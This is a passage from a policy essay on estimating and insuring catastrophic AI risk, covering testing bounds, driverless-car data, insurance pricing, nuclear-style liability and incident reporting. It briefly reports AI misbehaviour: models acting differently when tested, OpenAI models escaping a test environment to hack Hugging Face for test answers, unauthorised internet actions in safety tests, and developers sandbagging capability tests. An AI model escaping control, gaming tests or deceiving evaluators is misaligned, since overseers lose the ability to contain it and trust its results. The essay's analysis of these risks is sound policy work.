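Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These can represent such connections, but they need many more probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as defenders responding to attackers, who then respond to the new defence.

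Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers ask AI models to stand in for them. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives an AI model the profiles of several cybersecurity experts, gets an estimate for each, and averages the estimates. In tests, the estimates reflected the difficulty of the tasks and rose as the assumed AI became more capable. This is evidence that the method ranks cases correctly, but not that its probabilities are correct. Because the estimates all come from one model, they may also share its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues see a circularity in using AI models to estimate the risks of AI.

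### What testing without failure can show

Instead of building up a failure probability from parts, a developer can test the whole system. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound for large n is

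p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
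| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

An AI developer can easily run 30,000 short tests, but the result applies only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If they are rewordings of 300 situations, they may amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Attackers can also change the mix of requests after release. Suppose they discover a phrase that defeats the safeguards half the time, and 1 in 1,000 requests then includes it. The system now fails once in 2,000 requests, five times the original bound, even though the tests were sound when the developer ran them. Workshop participants also raised the concern that an AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

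Even a valid bound may be too weak for a system that people use constantly. At a million tasks a day, a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks allows up to 100 failures a day. Catastrophes are more naturally counted per year of the whole system's operation. If a model is in service for six months without causing one, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 0.5, or six catastrophes a year. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 years at the same confidence would take 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe.

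Engineers faced this problem with software long before modern AI. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. That figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where other risks had them. To find out what testing could show, they used the kind of prior distribution used earlier to update reactor accident rates. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants the same assurance for a million must more or less believe, before testing,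 that the program will run that long.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures reached 289 units after testing that lasted 22 times that long, and 1,054 units after testing that lasted 70 times that long. Testers find the most troublesome faults early, leaving many that each rarely cause a failure. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining an AI model, so strictly the failure-free record has to start again after either one.

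A good record with earlier versions gives only limited assurance about the next one. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, even assuming it is of the same kind as the earlier ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that very high software reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

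Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years. AI developers have an advantage because they can run more copies, and a million would reduce the time to just over one year. Butler and Finelli accept that testing is feasible for a program that people need only occasionally and can test in a fraction of a second. But someone has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test. This may be the main obstacle for an AI system that gives advice on biology or writes complex software.

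### Why driverless cars are different

Driverless cars show that an AI system's failure rate can be estimated when there is enough operating data. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. An insurer can base a premium on this rate without knowing anything about the neural networks in the car.

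There is less evidence about more serious crashes. The cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The cars are clearly safer than people on this measure, but their own rate could be anywhere from one such crash per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. The comparison also covers only the places and conditions in which the cars have driven. It leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

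The mileage is much weaker evidence about the risk of a faulty software update disabling the whole fleet. Each mile tests again how a car handles traffic, but running the same update on thousands of cars is closer to a single test of that update. American regulators require Waymo to report even minor crashes, so analysts can also study failures that did little harm. For catastrophic AI risks, however, Jackson and colleagues find that even near misses are poorly documented. That leaves little data for the precursor method, which nuclear analysts use to estimate the rate of an accident that has not yet happened.

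### The case for calculating anyway

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can support reasonable decisions even if nobody has tested it against outcomes. Without that test, nobody can show that the model is accurate, but waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. They also argue that building the model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because analysts have to write down how they think the harm would happen. This shows where they lack evidence and gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the assumptions behind each estimate and how much the result would change if those assumptions were wrong. If a large change in one input hardly affects the result, researchers can spend their time on another input.

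As with reactors, the method may also rank safeguards against AI-assisted attacks correctly even when its estimate of the yearly damage is wrong. In the cyberattack formula, an error in the number of criminal groups changes the estimated benefits of blocking emails and of stopping malware by the same proportion, so their order stays the same.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. If the models produce the same ranking, it probably does not depend on any one assumption, although all the models could share a mistake. They add that a rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which current models do not provide.

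Even a ranking of safeguards can be wrong, because attackers adapt to them. Suppose that 60% of the expected damage comes from deceptive emails and 40% from stolen passwords. If attackers didn't adapt, blocking the emails would prevent 60% of the damage, while halving the damage of every attack would prevent 50%. But if half of the criminals who used emails switch to stolen passwords and do just as much damage, blocking the emails prevents only 30%, so halving the damage of every attack is the better choice.

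## What could a charge for catastrophic AI risk rest on?

Insurers began covering AI before anyone could calculate how often it fails, because most business policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) in this category, so nobody has charged for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a sales campaign.

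### What insurers sell and what they exclude

The Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms on which most American liability insurers build their policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional AI exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a wider exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

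More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank analysis. Fathom sponsored the analysis and developed the verification scheme that the analysis recommends. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

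A few companies sell AI insurance. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors such as invented facts, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit and quarterly tests. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for its own risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. Developers also pass risk on to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it does protect customers against some copyright claims.

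To price such policies, Trout and colleagues propose a formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The accumulation loading allows for one flaw causing losses at many customers. Suppose an AI agent handles a million refunds a year, pays one in 10,000 wrongly, and loses $50 each time. The expected loss is $5,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.2 for accumulation gives $7,200, and a margin of 10% of the premium brings the premium to $8,000. The insurer can estimate the error rate by testing the agent before selling the policy, and can check the estimate against a few months of refunds.

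### Ordinary losses have a record

Insurers say they lack even this kind of data for most customers. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. Public incident databases rarely give costs, and the known amounts vary widely. False statements by AI systems cost Air Canada C$812 and led to a $110 million claim against Google.

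This gap is closing. Consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 recorded incidents doubled each year while AI use grew four and a half times each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks, and note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies.

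A falling rate of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about catastrophes. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting larger even as the number of incidents per use falls. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, and almost none above that.

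### Which losses count as AI losses?

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The tool was Binance's own, and security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the theft.

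An insurer's estimate of the average AI loss could change by billions of dollars depending on how "AI loss" is defined. If it means any loss in which AI played a part, the whole $6.3 billion counts, which is four times the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. If it means a loss that would not have happened without AI, the theft counts only if the thieves could not have found another way in. If it requires a model to malfunction, the theft may not count at all, since a hijacked tool can work exactly as designed. The definition also determines who pays a charge, because the weakness may lie in the model or in the access its owner gave it.

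Insurers and their customers have disputed such definitions before. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 presents the opposite problem. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. AI was clearly the cause, but the models touched no customer data, and CSIS found no substantial harm. If incidents were weighted by cost, the Binance theft would dominate the record and this break-in would barely count, although a model escaping its developer's control is much more like the catastrophes a charge is meant to cover.

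### Trout's proposal

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants to adapt the American nuclear liability system to developers of the most advanced models. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or what was harmed. For these events, liability would be:

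- strict, so that victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless
- exclusive, so that only the developer would be liable, and not its suppliers or customers
- limited, so that insurers would know the most they could have to pay

Developers would also have to carry insurance. Without it, Trout argues, a company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. The fastest-moving developer is likely to underestimate the danger most, and a premium would make it face an outsider's estimate every year. Compulsory cover would stop the safest developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with the riskiest ones.

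The proposal depends on insurers being able to price the risk and monitor developers. To show that they can price it, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the rate of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, and that this was the right order of magnitude, unlike the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000. But worldwide counts of core melts, with Fukushima counted as either one accident or three, mostly give rates between 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 3,700. Against those rates, the insurers' estimate was five to nine times too high and the government's was five to eleven times too low. The insurers were closer if the highest of these rates is used, and the government was closer if the lowest is used, so core melts alone do not show that the insurers estimated better.

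Nuclear insurers also did not need an accurate estimate of accident frequency, because they refunded much of the premiums when losses were low and sold policies that were small compared with their capital. Trout suggests that raising the AI cap far above about $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. A $200 billion cap would be 400 times the nuclear insurers' $500 million limit, so their experience is no evidence that insurers could price it.

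The evidence on monitoring is better. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and Trout and colleagues report that the inspection findings can change premiums by up to about 40%. Members of the industry's mutual property insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. After one utility ignored its warnings, the Institute took them to the utility's board, and two top executives lost their jobs.

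These inspectors had advantages that an AI insurer would lack. Reactors stay in one place and change slowly, and a federal regulator can shut them down. CSIS points out that AI models are built into millions of business processes with no common regulator. It also cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found in June 2026 that underwriters could not properly assess models with restricted access and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A law that made insurance compulsory could also require developers to give insurers access to their models.

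Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. According to legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make customers more secure. Trout accepts much of this criticism and proposes that AI developers avoid the competition by forming a mutual, as reactor owners did. Members that had to pay for each other's accidents would have good reason to watch each other. But the reactor owners' layer spreads an accident's cost over 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers sharing a $100 billion loss would owe $20 billion each.

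### Five possible bases

A charge could be based on a calculated probability, expert forecasts, a schedule of observable features, reported incidents, or a provisional rate that changes with experience.

| Basis | What it measures | How a developer could game it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated probability | Known paths to a catastrophe | Choose favourable assumptions | Far too low if a path is missing |
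| Expert forecasts | What informed people believe | Influence the choice of experts, or withhold information from them | Mistakes that most experts share |
| Schedule of features | Capability, scale of use and safeguards | Score low on capability tests, or add safeguards that only look good | Wrong weights, and no absolute level |
| Reported incidents | Near misses and failed safeguards | Look for fewer incidents, or classify them as minor | Penalises developers that report carefully |
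| Provisional rate | Losses so far | Lobby for a low starting rate, or settle claims quietly | Mistakes luck for safety |

Calculating the probability of a catastrophe makes the assumptions easy to challenge, but developers would supply many of the inputs because they know most about their own systems. Expert forecasts can include dangers that nobody has modelled. One way to back forecasts with money is a catastrophe bond, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens, so its price would reflect what they think of the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that such bonds would work well on their own, because investors know much less than developers and someone would still have to assess the risk.

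Basing the charge on a schedule of features would be closest to how insurers rate reactors. The Insurance Services Office scores American towns' fire protection in a similar way, and property insurers use the scores to set premiums. Those insurers can estimate from a long record of fires how much a better score reduces losses. An AI schedule would have no comparable record of catastrophes, so it could be used to divide a total charge among developers but not to determine the total.

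Scale of use is the easiest feature to measure, since developers keep records of it, but a charge based on sales to customers would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were in an internal test. Someone has to verify the other features. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a state can license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

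### Incident reports as precursors

State laws will supply some of the reports needed to estimate AI accident rates from near misses, the way nuclear analysts estimate reactor accident rates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers, and Illinois has passed a similar requirement.

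California's definition includes four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three require actual harm, so only the fourth reliably covers near misses. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. The state will publish only anonymised totals, which could help set a rate for the whole industry but not for one developer.

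Voluntary reports could fill some of the gap. CSIS recommends a database modelled on the one used in American aviation, which removes names from reports and offers the people who file them some protection from penalties. Pilots and controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year under those terms. If reports raised a developer's own charge, the developer would have a reason to stop filing them, so an insurer should use voluntary reports only to set the industry's overall rate.

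Even with complete incident reports, the chance that an incident leads to catastrophe would be the hardest number to estimate and would still depend on judgment. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Suppose developers record 10,000 such events a year. The annual probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 100 if each event has a one in a million chance of causing one, but 1 in 100,000 if that chance is one in a billion. A nuclear analyst can get the equivalent chance from a plant's event tree, but no comparable model exists for an escaped AI system.

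A provisional rate could start from any of the other bases, but a few years without a catastrophe would hardly change it. If an insurer starts at 1 in 610 a year and treats that as one catastrophe in 610 years of experience, ten more years without one would lower the rate only to 1 in 620. Most revisions would have to come from new evidence about capabilities and near misses.

### One catastrophe at three probabilities

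Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the direct cost in the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 2.1%. Such a disaster would cost far more than $100 billion, so each forecast implies at least that chance of a loss of $100 billion or more.

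Some researchers are now much more worried. In November 2026, Forbes Australia quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The quotation includes no number, so the table uses 10% as an illustration. The table spreads each probability evenly over its period, although the danger may well change as AI improves. The last column adds the Swiss government's risk loading for nuclear cover, which is 25% of the standard deviation of yearly losses.

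| Forecast | Chance per year | Expected damage per year | With risk loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.1% by 2100 | 1 in 3,600 | $28 million | $440 million |
| AI experts, 12% by 2100 | 1 in 610 | $164 million | $1.2 billion |
| Illustration, 10% in three years | 1 in 28 | $3.5 billion | $8.2 billion |

These charges are for the whole industry. A developer assigned a quarter of the risk under a schedule would pay $7 million, $41 million or $880 million a year without the loading. The highest charge is about 130 times the lowest. With the loading, it is 19 times the lowest, but the forecasts are no more certain.

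A regulator that trusted all three forecasts equally would charge their average, $1.2 billion, and 95% of that would come from the highest one. If the charge covered only a $500 million policy like a reactor's, the expected loss would range from $138,000 to $18 million a year, and the charge would leave out the other 99.5% of the damage.

### A rough charge or a safety rule?

The main argument for charging anyway is that not charging sets the price of the risk at zero, and every forecast in the table puts the risk above zero. Trout argues that even crude premiums help if they rise with the amount of AI a company develops and deploys, because the company then pays for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. A charge would also apply to dangers that rule-makers have not anticipated. Setting it too high would do less harm if the money went to reducing the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks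 from AI* (2024), Trout's companion paper, proposes that the government collect risk-based fees for catastrophes that nobody can insure and return the money to the industry for safety research.

The case for rules is that a developer can pay a charge and carry on. A developer that expects to dominate a market worth trillions of dollars might pay even $880 million a year without changing its plans. A charge based only on revenue or use also gives the developer no reason to add a safeguard, whereas a rule can require one directly. Preventing a catastrophe matters more than collecting money for it if money could not repair the damage.

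Trout and colleagues note that a detailed AI standard needs frequent revision because the field changes so fast, while one that only asks for "best practices" gives developers and auditors little guidance. Trout expects insurers' research to show regulators which rules are worth making, but does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

Regulators can sometimes justify a rule without settling how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe. It would prevent $14 million of expected damage a year on the superforecasters' estimate, $82 million on the experts' and $1.8 billion on the illustrative one. If the safeguard costs the industry $5 million a year, it is worth requiring on all three estimates. If it costs $50 million, it is worth requiring only on the higher two, so the regulator would have to decide which forecast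 to believe, just as it would to set a charge.
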